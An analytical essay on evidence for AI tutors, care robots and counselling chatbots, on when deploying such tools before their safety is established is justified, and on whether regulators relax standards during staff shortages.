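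A 2025 trial by Google and Eedi, a British maths-tutoring company, tested an AI called LearnLM that drafted messages to pupils, with a human tutor checking each one before it was sent. The tutors approved 76 per cent of the drafts with no changes or only trivial ones. Among 165 pupils in five British secondary schools, those with LearnLM solved 66.2 per cent of problems on the next topic, compared with 60.7 per cent for those with a human tutor alone. The sample was small, and both organisations had an interest in the outcome. If the result holds, one tutor could perhaps look after several pupils at once, which would make tutoring cheaper as well as better.

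### Care of old and ill people

Japan has spent more than a decade subsidising robots for its nursing homes. In *Robots and labor in nursing homes* (2025), Yong Suk Lee, Toshiaki Iizuka and Karen Eggleston surveyed homes over several years about the robots they used, including sensors that watch residents at night and machines that help lift them. Homes that adopted robots employed more care workers afterwards and found it easier to keep them. Workers spent more of their time on tasks that need a human touch. Residents had fewer pressure ulcers, and staff restrained them less often.

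This is the best evidence that technology can improve care. Its weakness is that well-run homes may be more likely both to buy robots and to treat staff and residents well. An earlier study by the same team partly dealt with this problem by using differences in subsidies between regions, and it also found more staff in homes with robots, mainly on flexible contracts. The result is disappointing for a government that hopes to manage with fewer carers, because robots made the work easier to staff but did not reduce the number of people needed to do it.

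Devices can also create work for staff. The anthropologist James Wright spent months in a Japanese nursing home researching *Robots Won't Save Japan* (2023). Staff soon stopped using a lifting machine because it was slow to fetch and set up. A humanoid robot led exercises, but staff had to stand beside it and copy its movements before residents would join in. One resident grew so attached to Paro, a robotic seal, that she refused to eat or go to bed without it.

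In an unusually good ten-week trial, published in 2017, Wendy Moyle and colleagues gave 415 people with dementia in 28 Australian care homes either Paro, the same robotic seal switched off, or their usual care. Residents looked at and talked to the working robot more than the switched-off one. In video recordings, residents with Paro also seemed less agitated than those receiving usual care, but agitation scores on a standard questionnaire did not differ among the groups. Much of the comfort apparently came from having something soft to hold, which costs far less than a robot.

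The evidence for talking companions is weaker. New York State's Office for the Aging has given hundreds of older people a tabletop device called ElliQ and reported a 95 per cent reduction in loneliness among users. There was no comparison group, and people who agree to try something new might have become less lonely anyway. People who disliked the device could also send it back, so the figure mainly reflects those who liked it enough to keep it.

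Phone calls may suit AI better, because many follow a script. In a 2023 trial by Ashwin Nayak and colleagues at Stanford, 32 adults with type 2 diabetes adjusted their insulin either with a voice assistant or through normal appointments. The assistant asked for blood sugar readings and applied rules set by the patient's doctor. Its users took a median of 15 days to reach the right dose, while most of the others had not reached it after eight weeks. The gain came largely from replacing contact every few weeks with daily contact, which human nurses could provide only at great cost.

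In 2025, a team at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta described AI calls to 2,000 mostly older patients who were due to report their blood pressure. The system reached 85 per cent of them, passed urgent cases to nurses and cut the cost per reading by almost 89 per cent. The team had no control group, so it couldn't show whether patients' health improved. Hippocratic AI, which sells AI nurse calls, published a larger safety test in which clinicians played patients in more than 300,000 calls. The company reported correct advice over 99 per cent of the time. Even an error rate of 0.6 per cent would mean 6,000 wrong answers in a million calls. Clinicians playing patients also probably describe symptoms more clearly than a confused 85-year-old does.

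### Which harms the trials could detect

The Turkish experiment detected harm within days because every pupil sat the same exam and the average score fell. Trials are good at detecting harm that affects many users, appears quickly and has an agreed measure. Counselling trials of this size would also have detected it if a chatbot had made most users more depressed, and none found this.

The trials of Kai, Limbic Care, ChatMind and Therabot were too small to rule out rare harms. They put 861 people in contact with a chatbot. Even if none of them had come to serious harm, the true rate could be as high as about 1 in 290, or roughly 3,500 per million users. The participants were also at lower risk than the people who can use a chatbot on the open market. The Therabot trial excluded people with active suicidal thoughts, mania or psychosis, and the Limbic trial excluded people who said they might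 harm themselves.

Even larger trials could miss rare but serious harms. Suppose 1 in 1,000 people on a waiting list seriously harm themselves within three months, and a chatbot doubles that rate. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the change, researchers would need about 23,500 people in each group, some seventy times as many as in the Kai trial. Reviewing conversations and recording near misses, as the Therabot staff did, is a more practical way to find such dangers. This can reveal problems before anyone is injured, but it requires people to read the conversations.

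Researchers have paid the least attention to slow harms to relationships. In the Kai trial, the loneliest students spent about twice as long with the chatbot as the least lonely and gained the most relief from anxiety. But in 2025, Cathy Mengying Fang and colleagues at MIT and OpenAI followed 981 adults using ChatGPT for four weeks, and those who used it most each day were lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable at the end. People chose how much to use it, so loneliness may have caused the heavy use. Both findings may also be true, since a chatbot can calm a lonely person and still take up time they would have spent with others. The Kai trial's main outcomes did not include contact with friends, and twelve weeks may be too short for friendships to lapse.

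None of these trials tested for loss of privacy, which can take years to appear.

### Helping staff or replacing them

AI that helps staff has the better record in teaching and care. Tutor CoPilot raised pupils' results, especially for pupils with weaker tutors, and residents were treated better in Japanese care homes that had robots. Nobody has reported serious harm from either, although staff who rely on such tools may lose skill over a longer period than the studies covered. The evidence for helping staff with AI is weaker in counselling. *Generative AI–Enabled Therapy Support Tool for Improved Clinical Outcomes and Patient Engagement* followed 244 patients in group CBT at five NHS services. Patients who used the Limbic Care app between sessions had better attendance and outcomes, but they were not randomly assigned to it, so much of the difference could be because keener patients were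 more likely to use it.

AI used in place of people has had more mixed results. Students using Kai did better than those in group therapy, and students using the Harvard tutor did better than those in a good class, but pupils using the ordinary chatbot in Turkey did worse than those using a textbook. The successful tools still relied on people, as clinicians monitored Kai and Therabot and teachers wrote the material for the Harvard tutor. People who turn to a general chatbot because they can't find a counsellor don't have this human support, so the good results from supervised products don't show that an unsupervised one is safe.

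However, the safer option does little to relieve the shortage. Tutor CoPilot helps tutors teach better, but each tutor still has the same number of pupils, and the Japanese homes hired more staff. Software that checks in with patients between sessions may speed up recovery and so free some appointments, but none of these studies measured how many. The largest savings come from removing the human from the conversation, as in the blood pressure calls. The case for this is strongest where the task is narrow, the rules are known in advance and a nurse responds when something goes wrong.

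## When is it right to deploy before safety is established?

If an AI counselling service works, delaying it until researchers have tested it harms the people who go without help in the meantime. *AI as a Therapist, Companion, and Romantic Partner* cites a World Health Organization survey in which between 35.5 and 50.3 per cent of serious cases of mental illness in high-income countries had received no treatment for a year. In England, only about half of people with common mental health problems get treatment, and most of those get medication, not therapy, according to the Centre for Mental Health's *Unequal benefits unequal harms* (2026). A person with no service has less to lose from an unproven one, and may reasonably accept a risk that someone with a good counsellor would refuse.

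### What delay costs

The classic attempt to measure the losses from caution is the economist Sam Peltzman's 1973 study of American medicines. In 1962 Congress began requiring proof that a new drug worked before the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) could approve it. Peltzman used earlier market trends to predict how many new drugs would have appeared without the law. *Peltzman Revisited* (Mulligan, 2021) gives his prediction as 41 a year, compared with the 16 that appeared. American launches also fell by 54 per cent relative to British ones, so a worldwide slowdown in drug discovery can't explain the whole drop.

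Having fewer drugs was probably a loss, because the law does not seem to have kept out only useless ones. If it had, drugs that passed the FDA's new test should have held their sales better than earlier drugs, since a useless drug should lose sales as doctors find out that it doesn't work. In fact, they held their sales no better. Peltzman concluded that the law's net cost to patients was about the same as a 5 to 10 per cent tax on their prescriptions.

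Mulligan adds that people who can't get an approved treatment often turn to untested ones that the FDA doesn't control, as many did before COVID-19 vaccines arrived. The Becker Friedman Institute reports Mulligan's estimate that a half-year delay to those vaccines cost the United States about a trillion dollars. Similarly, if a regulator holds back an app whose staff monitor conversations but leaves general chatbots alone, people waiting for counselling will probably use the chatbots instead.

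Both examples support early access less than they seem to. American drug companies had been submitting evidence of safety since 1938, so Peltzman measured only the added cost of requiring proof of benefit. The vaccines went through trials with tens of thousands of people before the FDA authorised them. Peltzman's method also assumes that buyers stop using products that don't help, which is doubtful for chatbots. In the Limbic Care trial, people given the app opened it far more often than people given the workbook opened theirs, but they improved no more.

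### How much evidence a severe illness calls for

American drug trials conventionally give an ineffective drug a 2.5 per cent chance of passing, whatever the disease. A regulator can approve a drug that doesn't work, which exposes patients to side effects for no benefit, or reject one that does, which leaves them ill. Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019), in *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?*, calculated the approval threshold and trial size that minimise the total expected harm to patients, including those who take part in the trial or wait for its results.

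They scored the severity of each disease from 0 to 1, using American data on deaths and disability. Existing treatments lower the score. The side effects of a useless drug count as 0.07 per patient for every disease, and each drug starts with an even chance of working. If S is the severity and p is the probability that the drug works once the results are in, the model implies that the regulator should approve it when

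p × S > (1 − p) × 0.07

The left side is the expected harm from rejecting the drug, and the right side is the expected harm from approving it. The table gives results from *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?* (Montazerhodjat and Lo, 2015), an earlier version of the paper, along with the minimum probability calculated from this rule.

| Disease | Severity | Approve if the chance that it works exceeds | Chance that a useless drug passes | Patients in each half of the trial |
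|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pancreatic cancer | 0.71 | 9% | 27.9% | 1,027 |
| Hypertensive heart disease | 0.27 | 21% | 8.1% | 1,633 |
| HIV/AIDS | 0.10 | 41% | 2.8% | 2,087 |
| Prostate cancer | 0.05 | 58% | 1.2% | 2,414 |

The 2019 paper puts the acceptable chance of a useless drug passing at 23.9 to 27.8 per cent for pancreatic cancer and 1.2 to 1.5 per cent for prostate cancer. On these figures, the usual 2.5 per cent is much too strict for a deadly disease with no good treatment and too lax for a milder one. The acceptable chance also depends heavily on how likely the drug is thought to work beforehand. If experts gave a pancreatic cancer drug a 60 per cent chance of working instead of 50, it would be 51.2 per cent.

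By this reasoning, weaker evidence would be enough to deploy AI counselling for people with severe depression who have no prospect of treatment, while deploying it for people with mild stress would require stronger evidence than usual. A company would still have to run a trial. Even the pancreatic cancer trial needs about 2,050 patients, twice as many as the Kai trial had.

The fixed figure of 0.07 is hard to defend for a chatbot, because a chatbot that mishandles a message about suicide does the most harm to the people who are most ill. If that harm grows in proportion to severity, it cancels out the reason for accepting weaker evidence when users are severely ill, and the evidence for them must be as strong as for anyone else.

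### Harms that are hard to undo

Acemoglu and Lensman's *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024) makes the economic case for going slowly. In their model, the sectors of an economy can switch to a new technology that may later cause a disaster, after which some can't switch back. Each year without a disaster makes it less likely that one will ever come. Society should therefore start with the least dangerous sectors and add others as confidence grows. Roughly, a sector should switch when the yearly gain exceeds the chance of a disaster that year, times the chance of being stuck with the technology, times the lasting loss.

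In their illustration, the technology has a 20 per cent chance of being disastrous. If it is, the disaster comes after 20 years on average, does damage worth one to five times a sector's output, and leaves half of the sectors using the technology unable to give it up. After 20 quiet years, the chance that a disaster is still to come has fallen only to about 8 per cent. Full adoption should take about 40 years, or almost 60 if the technology improves faster. Faster improvement calls for more patience because a more capable technology does more damage, while a short delay matters little next to the gains still ahead. (If the possible damage is small, faster improvement calls for faster adoption.)

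The forty-year figure can't tell us how long a counselling app should wait, because its inputs are rough guesses about a whole economy. But Acemoglu and Lensman's point that adoption can be hard to reverse still applies. Their own example is secondary schools, which may be unable to give up chatbots even after it becomes clear that pupils learn less. They also show that private firms adopt too early when some of the damage falls on others.

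### Harms that only use reveals

Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, reaches a very different conclusion by changing one assumption. Acemoglu and Lensman assume that society learns about the danger at the same speed however many sectors use the technology, which Gans calls "lab learning". Gans instead assumes that harm is discovered only through use, and sooner if more people use the technology, so society learns nothing about the danger by waiting.

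Gans's model has two periods. The technology brings a benefit b in each period and, with probability μ, does damage d, which is larger than b. Using it fully in the first period reveals whether it is harmful, and a planner can then withdraw it. If δ is the weight given to the second period, deploying is worthwhile when

μ < (1 + δ)b / (d + δb)

(The 2024 draft has a minus sign in the denominator, but the steps of its proof give a plus.) Without learning, the condition would be the stricter μ < b/d. A planner may therefore be right to deploy something with a negative expected value in the first period, because the knowledge gained is worth more than the loss.

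Gans also considers irreversible adoption. In the table, an optimist is a planner who would deploy on present evidence, and a pessimist is one who would not.

| Effect of learning on early adoption | Reversible | Irreversible |
|---|---|---|
| Only use reveals harm | Faster | Slower for optimists, but pessimists may start on a small scale |
| Harm comes to light without use | No change | Slower for optimists, no change for pessimists |

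Acemoglu and Lensman disagree with Gans less than it seems, because they accept in their conclusion that early use might teach society something and so justify experiments in a few sectors. Which assumption is right depends on the harm. Replayed conversations can expose many unsafe replies without any users, and a small trial can expose a loss of learning, as the Turkish trial did. Damage to friendships takes time to appear, however many people use the tool. Gans's assumption fits rare harms best, since only very large numbers of users will reveal them.

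Deploying an AI system reveals its harms only if somebody measures them. Hundreds of millions of people have used general chatbots for several years, but nobody knows whether chatbots raise or lower the number of suicides, because nobody has recorded how users fared compared with similar people who didn't use one.

### A worked example

Suppose an AI counselling service for 1,000 users produces 20 units of benefit a year and, with equal probability, either 10 or 30 units of harm. Its net value is either +10 or −10 a year, so deploying it now has an expected value of 0. If the provider first runs a one-year trial and deploys only if harm is low, there is a 50% chance of a net benefit of 10 a year and a 50% chance that the service is not deployed. The expected value after the trial is therefore 5 a year.

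| Expected net value per 1,000 users | First year | Each later year |
|---|---|---|
| Deploy now and never measure harm | 0 | 0 |
| Deploy now, measure harm, withdraw if it is high | 0 | 5 |
| Deploy now, measure harm, but be unable to withdraw | 0 | 0 |
| Run a trial, then deploy if harm is low | 0 | 5 |
| Spend the same money on a human service | 12 | 12 |

The gain of 5 units comes entirely from being able to stop. A provider that can measure harm during normal use and withdraw the service does as well as one that runs a trial first. If withdrawal is impossible, only the trial protects users. A less reliable trial produces a smaller gain, which falls to 3 units if the trial is wrong one time in five.

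Different odds change the choice. With a 70 per cent chance that harm is low, a provider that waits gives up an expected gain of 4 in the first year. But if it couldn't withdraw after deploying, it would gain only 4 a year, compared with 7 a year after a trial, so waiting would come out ahead by the end of the third year. With a 30 per cent chance of low harm, deploying to everyone loses 4 in the first year and gains 3 in each later year, assuming the provider can withdraw. This is the position of Gans's pessimist, who comes out ahead in the third year. A trial with 100 users would lose only 0.4, though, and would reveal as much if the harm is common enough to show up among so few people.

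The human service, at 12, is worth more than even an AI that has proved safe, but 12 is hard to reach. In the earlier example, an AI session cost 5 and a counsellor's session 100, so the money for 1,000 AI users would pay for only 50 people to see a counsellor. Each of the 50 would have to gain 24 times as much as a user of the safe AI. If paying clinicians to monitor the AI raised its cost to 25 a session, the money for 1,000 AI users would pay for 250 people to see a counsellor, and each would have to gain about five times as much as an AI user. The human service is therefore the better choice mainly when the AI needs close supervision or helps each user only a little, and only if there are counsellors to hire.

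### Is it better than nothing?

Supporters of early deployment often say that an AI counsellor is better than nothing. In *Growing Ethical Concerns Surround AI Therapy Chatbots*, the bioethicist Amitabha Palmer makes the more careful claim that the tools are not better than in-person therapy but may help people past barriers that would otherwise have stopped them. In the worked example, the AI is better than nothing only if harm is low, so anyone who calls it better than nothing before a trial is assuming the trial's result.

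For some users, the alternative to AI is no help at all. One person in Varadarajan and colleagues' survey was on a waiting list for therapy and talked to an AI whenever upsetting memories came back. Stamatis and colleagues report that Ash users who mentioned difficulty in getting therapy rated the chatbot as more helpful, whereas cost made little difference to these ratings. Shame, like a waiting list, can keep people from getting help. But most of the people in Varadarajan's survey were already in professional care, and many others have a friend they could ring.

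AI may also replace human help that people would otherwise have sought. Ueda surveyed 1,805 American adults under 50 in October 2025. Of those who had ever seen a mental health professional, 28.4 per cent said they went less often since they had begun using AI for the same purpose. Some may have recovered or run out of money, so AI didn't necessarily cause the change. Still, even if only a minority of users give up human help, their loss can exceed the AI's total benefit. Suppose a quarter of the 1,000 users would otherwise have seen a counsellor and gained five times as much as from the safe AI. Those 250 users lose 12.5 units of human help, while the AI gives all 1,000 users 10 units in total.

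Giving a chatbot to everyone on a waiting list could make this worse. According to *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026), such support has an advantage only for people who choose it, but it shifts preferences even among those who don't. Some patients might get little from the chatbot yet be less inclined to see a counsellor when their turn comes.

The tool can also delay the human service. If ministers respond to a new chatbot by putting off hiring counsellors for a year, patients lose 12 units. Deploying a safe AI worth 10 units still benefits patients on average unless the chance of such a delay is above 83 per cent. An untested AI has an expected value of 0, so any chance of delay makes deploying it harmful on average. Nobody has measured how often such delays happen, but the advice to stop training radiologists shows that people do make such plans.

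Users' consent can justify a risk to themselves, provided they know about it. *Keeping an AI on the mental health of vulnerable populations* describes how Koko, an emotional-support company, used GPT-3, an early language model, to support about 4,000 people in distress without asking them. Many felt betrayed when they found out. Even willing users may have little idea of the risk. The Pew Research Center's *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (2026) reports that 36 per cent of American adults said chatbots hurt people who use them for depression more than they help, 17 per cent said the opposite, and many of the rest were unsure. If nobody has measured the risk, a provider can still tell users that.

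Consent is weaker evidence when the only alternative is to go without, since a desperate person may agree to almost anything. One remedy is to consult patients as a group before any particular product is on offer. Montazerhodjat and Lo suggest that a board of patients' representatives advise the FDA on how bad each kind of mistake would be, while officials still make the decisions. People on waiting lists could give similar advice on AI counselling, and parents could do so on AI tutors.

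### A test for early access

These arguments justify offering an AI service before its safety is established if all of the following are true:

1. The users have a serious need and can't get human help in time. The provider has checked this and not inferred it from a national shortage.
2. Developers have already run the laboratory tests and small trials that could reveal common harms.
3. The provider limits the number of users, records what happens to them and compares them with similar people who don't have the tool.
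4. It can withdraw the service within days and has people ready to help those who relied on it.
5. Users keep their place in the queue, and the money for human staff stays where it was.
6. Users know that the service is unproven and can refuse it without losing anything.
7. The provider has published the results that would end the service and the date on which permission runs out.

The expiry date is the easiest of these to check from outside. Under justified early access, the service stops on that date unless somebody produces good evidence. If the standard has simply eroded, the service continues until somebody proves harm, which may take many years when the harm is rare or slow. Drug regulators seem to follow a similar principle when they relax their methods. The FDA's 2026 draft guidance lets companies use more flexible statistics in drug trials, but *Regulatory Expectations for Bayesian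 Methods in Drug and Biologic Clinical Trials* (2026) notes that companies must meet a higher bar for trial design.

A service run like the Therabot trial, with a waiting-list comparison group, staff reading the messages and a fixed end date, could meet most of these conditions. An app that an employer keeps because employees open it often would fail several of them, even if every user was on a waiting list for care.

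## Do regulators lower their standards when services are short?

Regulators do relax safety rules when services are short of staff, and they often give the shortage as a reason. But they usually relax the rules for everyone, including places that have enough staff, so shortage explains only part of the decision. With AI, officials have mostly talked about innovation and access, and shortage has played a smaller, less direct part.

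Older staffing and licensing rules show most clearly how shortages affect regulators' standards, because politicians had no new industry to promote when they relaxed those rules.

### Nursing home staffing

In May 2024 the Biden administration set the first national minimum staffing levels for American nursing homes. The rule would have required each home to provide 3.48 hours of nursing per resident per day, including 0.55 hours from a registered nurse and 2.45 from an aide, and to keep a registered nurse on site 24 hours a day. Four in five homes would have had to add staff, according to KFF Health News' *Nursing Home Industry Wants Trump To Rescind Staffing Mandate*.

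The minimums never took effect. A federal judge in Texas struck them down in April 2025. Operators had called them unworkable during a shortage of health workers, as Axios' *Court tosses Biden nursing home staffing standard* (2025) reports. The judge instead ruled that the agency had no authority to set minimums without considering each home's needs, according to KFF's *Texas Judge Overturns Controversial Nursing Facility Staffing Rule* (2025). A court in Iowa also ruled against the minimums in June, and in July Congress barred the government from enforcing them until the end of September 2034. The health department, HHS, repealed them in December. Homes still need a registered nurse for only eight hours a day, as they did before 2024, so residents have the same protection as before but not the stronger protection the government had promised.

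A shortage of nurses was a prominent official reason for the repeal. The notice in the Federal Register (2025) cites a projected national shortage of 295,800 nurses and warns that rural and tribal homes might close. Officials carelessly wrote that only 63,720 people would be working as full-time registered nurses in 2030. The country has about three million registered nurses, and 63,720 is HRSA's projection of the shortfall. HHS also presented the repeal as part of President Trump's deregulation campaign, and its secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., said that "rigid, one-size-fits-all mandates fail patients".

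The shortage argument fits only a small part of what the government did. The savings estimated in the government's own tables add up, over ten years, to about $9 billion for rural homes and $46 billion for the rest, so five-sixths of the relief goes to places that hardly figure in the argument. The 2024 rule already allowed exemptions, and a government worried about remote areas could have widened them.

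State minimums have not caused closures either, according to Penn LDI, a health policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania. It describes a 2026 study by its director, Rachel Werner, and colleagues, which covered nearly 6,900 homes in 22 states over 14 years. The minimums raised staffing, and labour costs rose by about $273,000 a year per home, but revenue rose by $546,000. Werner finds the extra revenue puzzling and suggests that some states may have raised their payments at the same time. KFF Health News reports that many homes in the strictest states remain below the legal minimum. A national rule with real enforcement could still have closed some homes, but the study's findings make a wave of closures unlikely.

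The repeal may lead to many deaths. Werner (2026) told the government that the minimums would have saved about 13,000 lives a year. McKnight's, a trade publication, reports that this estimate was extrapolated from a study of California and commissioned by Senator Elizabeth Warren, who supports the minimums. By the government's figures, the repeal saves homes, residents and payers $5.5 billion a year and costs Medicare $326 million. If the estimate of lives is right, the country saves roughly $400,000 for each death it could have prevented. American agencies usually value preventing a death at more than $10 million. Nursing home residents have fewer years left than most people, and the true number of deaths could be far lower, but the government's accounting statement leaves deaths out altogether.

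Lobbying is another possible explanation. According to The New Republic, nursing home executives gave about $4.8 million to MAGA Inc., a pro-Trump fund, from August 2025 onwards and got a meeting with the president. ProPublica reports that one owner gave the fund $5 million that August, so the two counts can't cover the same donors. In *Staffing Mandate Was Already Dead by Time of Trump Lunch* (2026), Mark Parkinson denies any connection between the donations and the repeal. He used to run the industry's main trade group, but he is right about the order of events, since the courts and Congress had acted before August. At most, the donations helped turn a nine-year pause into a permanent repeal.

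### Emergency teaching licences

Many American states let people teach before they have finished their training or passed the usual exams. In 2020 Massachusetts began offering an emergency licence to anyone with a bachelor's degree, because the pandemic had closed the test centres. Andrew Bacher-Hicks, Olivia Chi and colleagues at Boston University found that pupils of the new emergency-licensed teachers made about as much progress as pupils of other new teachers. Ben Backes and Dan Goldhaber found similar results in New Jersey in 2023. Many of these teachers had already worked in schools or started qualifying, so some were missing little more than a test result.

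Texas went further with a 2015 law that lets school districts exempt themselves from the requirement to hire certified teachers. By 2023, about a third of newly hired teachers had no certificate. Jacob Kirksey of Texas Tech University reported in 2024 that pupils of new uncertified teachers fell about four months behind in reading and three in maths. The loss did not appear when the teacher had already worked in a Texas public school, for example as a classroom assistant. Converting test scores into months of learning is imprecise, and schools that hire uncertified teachers often have other problems. Still, the contrast with Massachusetts makes sense, because dropping an exam seems to do little harm when heads have already watched the applicant work with children, but much more when nobody has.

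A much older study of New York City teachers, published by Thomas Kane, Jonah Rockoff and Douglas Staiger in 2008, supports the same conclusion. Certified and uncertified teachers differed little in effectiveness on average, but teachers within each group varied very widely, so a school could learn little from a certificate about who would teach well.

All these studies compare one teacher with another. During a shortage, the alternative may be a class of 40 or a different substitute every week, and an untrained teacher who stays all year might well do better. So even the Texan results don't prove that schools were wrong to hire untrained teachers. They do show that the shortage harmed pupils in a way that doesn't appear in vacancy statistics, because a post held by an untrained teacher counts as filled.

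### Prescribing online

American law normally requires a doctor to examine a patient in person before prescribing a controlled drug over the internet. The government suspended this requirement in March 2020, when the pandemic made visits dangerous. It has extended the suspension repeatedly since the emergency ended, most often arguing that patients would otherwise lose their treatment. The fourth extension runs to the end of 2026.

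Two companies, Cerebral and Done, used the suspension to sell treatment for attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) by subscription. Many of their customers had struggled to find a psychiatrist. Prosecutors said Cerebral had pushed its clinicians to prescribe more stimulants because patients who received them kept their subscriptions longer. Cerebral agreed in 2024 to pay more than $3.6 million to avoid prosecution. Done limited first appointments to 30 minutes, discouraged follow-up visits and arranged prescriptions for more than 40 million stimulant pills. A jury convicted its founder, Ruthia He, and its clinical president, David Brody, in November 2025.

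The same suspension seems to have helped treat opioid addiction by letting doctors start patients on buprenorphine, a drug that reduces cravings, after a video or telephone call. In a 2023 study of people on Medicare, Christopher Jones and colleagues found that the odds of dying from an overdose were about a third lower among those who received addiction treatment remotely, though these patients may have been more stable to begin with. The main worry about misuse was that buprenorphine would account for a larger share of overdose deaths after the change, but another team found that it did not.

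Untreated opioid addiction often kills, whereas a delay in treating ADHD is miserable but rarely fatal. The drugs' sellers also differed. Done made money only as long as its patients kept taking the pills, so it had little reason to tell anyone that they didn't need them. The in-person visit had been a check on such companies, and the government removed it without replacing it.

Stopping a bad service also put patients at risk. When the authorities arrested Done's leaders in 2024, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention warned that 30,000 to 50,000 patients might lose their medication, which was scarce at the time.

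### The FDA's TEMPO pilot

In December 2025 the FDA announced TEMPO, a pilot that lets companies offer health software before the agency has authorised it. This is a clear case of regulatory forbearance, in which a regulator chooses not to enforce a requirement that would otherwise apply. According to the FDA's *TEMPO for Digital Health Devices Pilot*, a company first describes its product and asks the agency not to enforce particular requirements. The FDA may then request safety data, a plan for monitoring patients, performance goals and a timetable for seeking ordinary authorisation. A company accepted into the pilot collects data from real patients and is expected to use that data in its application for authorisation.

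TEMPO covers only patients in ACCESS, a payment model that Medicare launched in July 2026. Under ACCESS, Medicare makes recurring payments to organisations that manage chronic conditions such as diabetes or depression, and rewards improvements in patients' health instead of paying for each appointment. TEMPO removes the legal obstacle, while the money comes from ACCESS. The FDA (2026) announced TEMPO's first participant, the glucose sensor company Dexcom, on 22 July. *4 companies sign on to FDA's digital device pilot* (Becker's Behavioral Health) reports that three more had joined by 21 August.

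| Company | What it offers | For whom |
|---|---|---|
| Dexcom | Glucose readings with AI advice | People with or at risk of type 2 diabetes |
| SonderMind | Phone app used alongside therapy or medication | Adults with moderate depression or anxiety |
| Limbic | AI that delivers CBT by telephone | Medicare patients with significant depression or anxiety |
| Cadence | Help for clinicians in adjusting blood pressure drugs | Adults with stage 2 hypertension |

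Limbic and Cadence use generative AI. Limbic's product, Unpacked, holds 20-minute therapy sessions by voice and works even on a landline. Fierce Healthcare's *Limbic selected to FDA pilot, will test voice AI therapy* reports that a clinician remains responsible for each patient, reviews the sessions and receives an alert when something seems wrong. Limbic sent the FDA more than 100 pages of documents, including nine published clinical studies. Its record is mixed, because its earlier app did no better than a workbook.

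In the launch announcement for TEMPO, the FDA talked about access, innovation and evidence, and its commissioner, Marty Makary, said he wanted to "encourage the use of digital technologies that meet people where they are". Officials did not cite a shortage of clinicians as a reason for the programme. Only American manufacturers can take part. The FDA says this makes inspections easier, though it also suits a government that wants to favour domestic companies.

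Limbic's chief executive, Ross Harper, talks about shortage much more openly. He told Fierce Healthcare that the AI makes his company "less scale-limited by clinician supply". He also called the ACCESS payment rates pretty low and said that they almost assume the use of new technology. If he is right, cost disease can put pressure on the FDA through Medicare's payment rates, even if no official mentions a shortage. The payment can't cover much of a therapist's time, so the companies that apply are those whose products need little of it. The FDA then has to decide whether to let them in without the usual proof.

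TEMPO has real safeguards. The FDA expects to admit only about ten companies for each of four groups of conditions, requires a clinician to supervise the patients, and excludes products that could pose a serious risk. That exclusion is hard to reconcile with Limbic's product, because people with significant depression are at higher risk of suicide. The FDA is presumably relying on the clinicians to catch emergencies.

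*Staying on TEMPO*, a guide by the law firm ArentFox Schiff, pointed out at the launch that the FDA had not specified how much evidence a company needs to enter the pilot. The FDA's list of participants, *Participant Selected for TEMPO for Digital Health Devices Pilot* (2026), states that the agency has not yet evaluated whether the products work for these purposes. The FDA may also waive its rules on informed consent and ethics committee review, which normally protect people in research. The pilot meets part of the test for early access by limiting the number of participants and recording outcomes, but its published terms do not require a comparison group or a fixed end date.

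### Wellness products

On 6 January 2026 the FDA issued new guidance on "general wellness" products, which it doesn't regulate as medical devices because they carry little risk and only promote a healthy life. The guidance lets more products qualify, including some wearable devices that estimate blood pressure. FDA commissioner Marty Makary presented the change at a technology fair in Las Vegas as a way to reduce regulation and help innovation.

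Whether the FDA regulates a counselling chatbot depends mostly on how the company describes it. According to *Is AI therapy FDA-approved?* (Moen, 2026), a product may claim to help with stress and stay unregulated, but a claim to help treat an anxiety disorder makes it subject to regulation. Two companies could therefore sell the same chatbot to people who want help with an anxiety disorder, and the FDA would regulate only the version advertised for that purpose. This loophole predates the 2026 guidance, since the previous version also allowed claims about stress.

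The loophole may become more attractive when people can't find a counsellor, because they are more willing to treat a wellness app as therapy. Suzanne Levy Friedman, a lawyer interviewed by MedTech Dive, said that most generative AI tools are "dancing around the FDA-regulated space", but that the FDA has not changed how it regulates software that does count as a medical device.

### Prescription renewals in Utah

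Utah has a state office that can suspend rules for companies that test AI under an agreement. In January 2026 it announced a year-long pilot with Doctronic, a company whose AI renews prescriptions without a doctor's decision. Patients pay about $4. The pilot covers some 190 common drugs for chronic conditions. It excludes controlled drugs, such as strong painkillers and stimulants, and so avoids the kind of drug that caused the trouble at Done.

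Officials hoped that easier renewals would stop patients from running out of medicine. But Utah has also promoted itself as a good place for AI companies, and Margaret Busse, who heads the state's commerce department, described its approach as "a vital balance between fostering innovation and ensuring consumer safety". Industrial policy explains the pilot at least as well as a shortage of doctors does. A renewal is also a narrow task, and a pharmacist still sees the prescription.

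Doctors check the first 250 renewals in each class of drugs, after which the AI works with less supervision. Even if they found no errors in those 250, the true error rate could be as high as 1.2 per cent. Doctronic had earlier reported that its AI's treatment plans matched those of doctors in 99.2 per cent of 500 urgent cases, but planning urgent treatment is a different task from renewing prescriptions, and a plan can match one doctor's and still be wrong. The most useful result from the pilot would be how often the reviewing doctors overruled the AI, and whether any of the errors they caught would have hurt somebody.

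### Signs that shortage is the real reason

If officials relaxed a rule mainly because of a shortage, we would expect them to limit the change to places that lack staff and to end it when the staff arrive. California does roughly this with some of its emergency teaching permits, which last a year and require the school to show that it searched for a qualified teacher. The other changes don't seem to be limited in this way.

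| Change | Only where staff are short? | When it ends |
|---|---|---|
| California's emergency teaching permits | Yes | After a year |
| Massachusetts's emergency licences | No, the whole state | The state later stopped issuing them |
| Repeal of nursing home minimums | No, every home | Never |
| Online prescribing of controlled drugs | No, the whole country | Extended four times |
| TEMPO | No, any suitable ACCESS patient | No fixed date |
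| Wellness guidance | No, every product that qualifies | Never |
| Utah's prescription pilot | No, the whole state | After a year, unless renewed |

Officials who relax a rule everywhere, rather than only where services are short, may still be sincere about the shortage. A broad change is easier to run than a targeted one, and a patient in a well-staffed city can still have trouble getting an appointment. But a broad change exposes people who had a good alternative to the same risk as people who had none, and the case for accepting weaker evidence applies only to those who had none.

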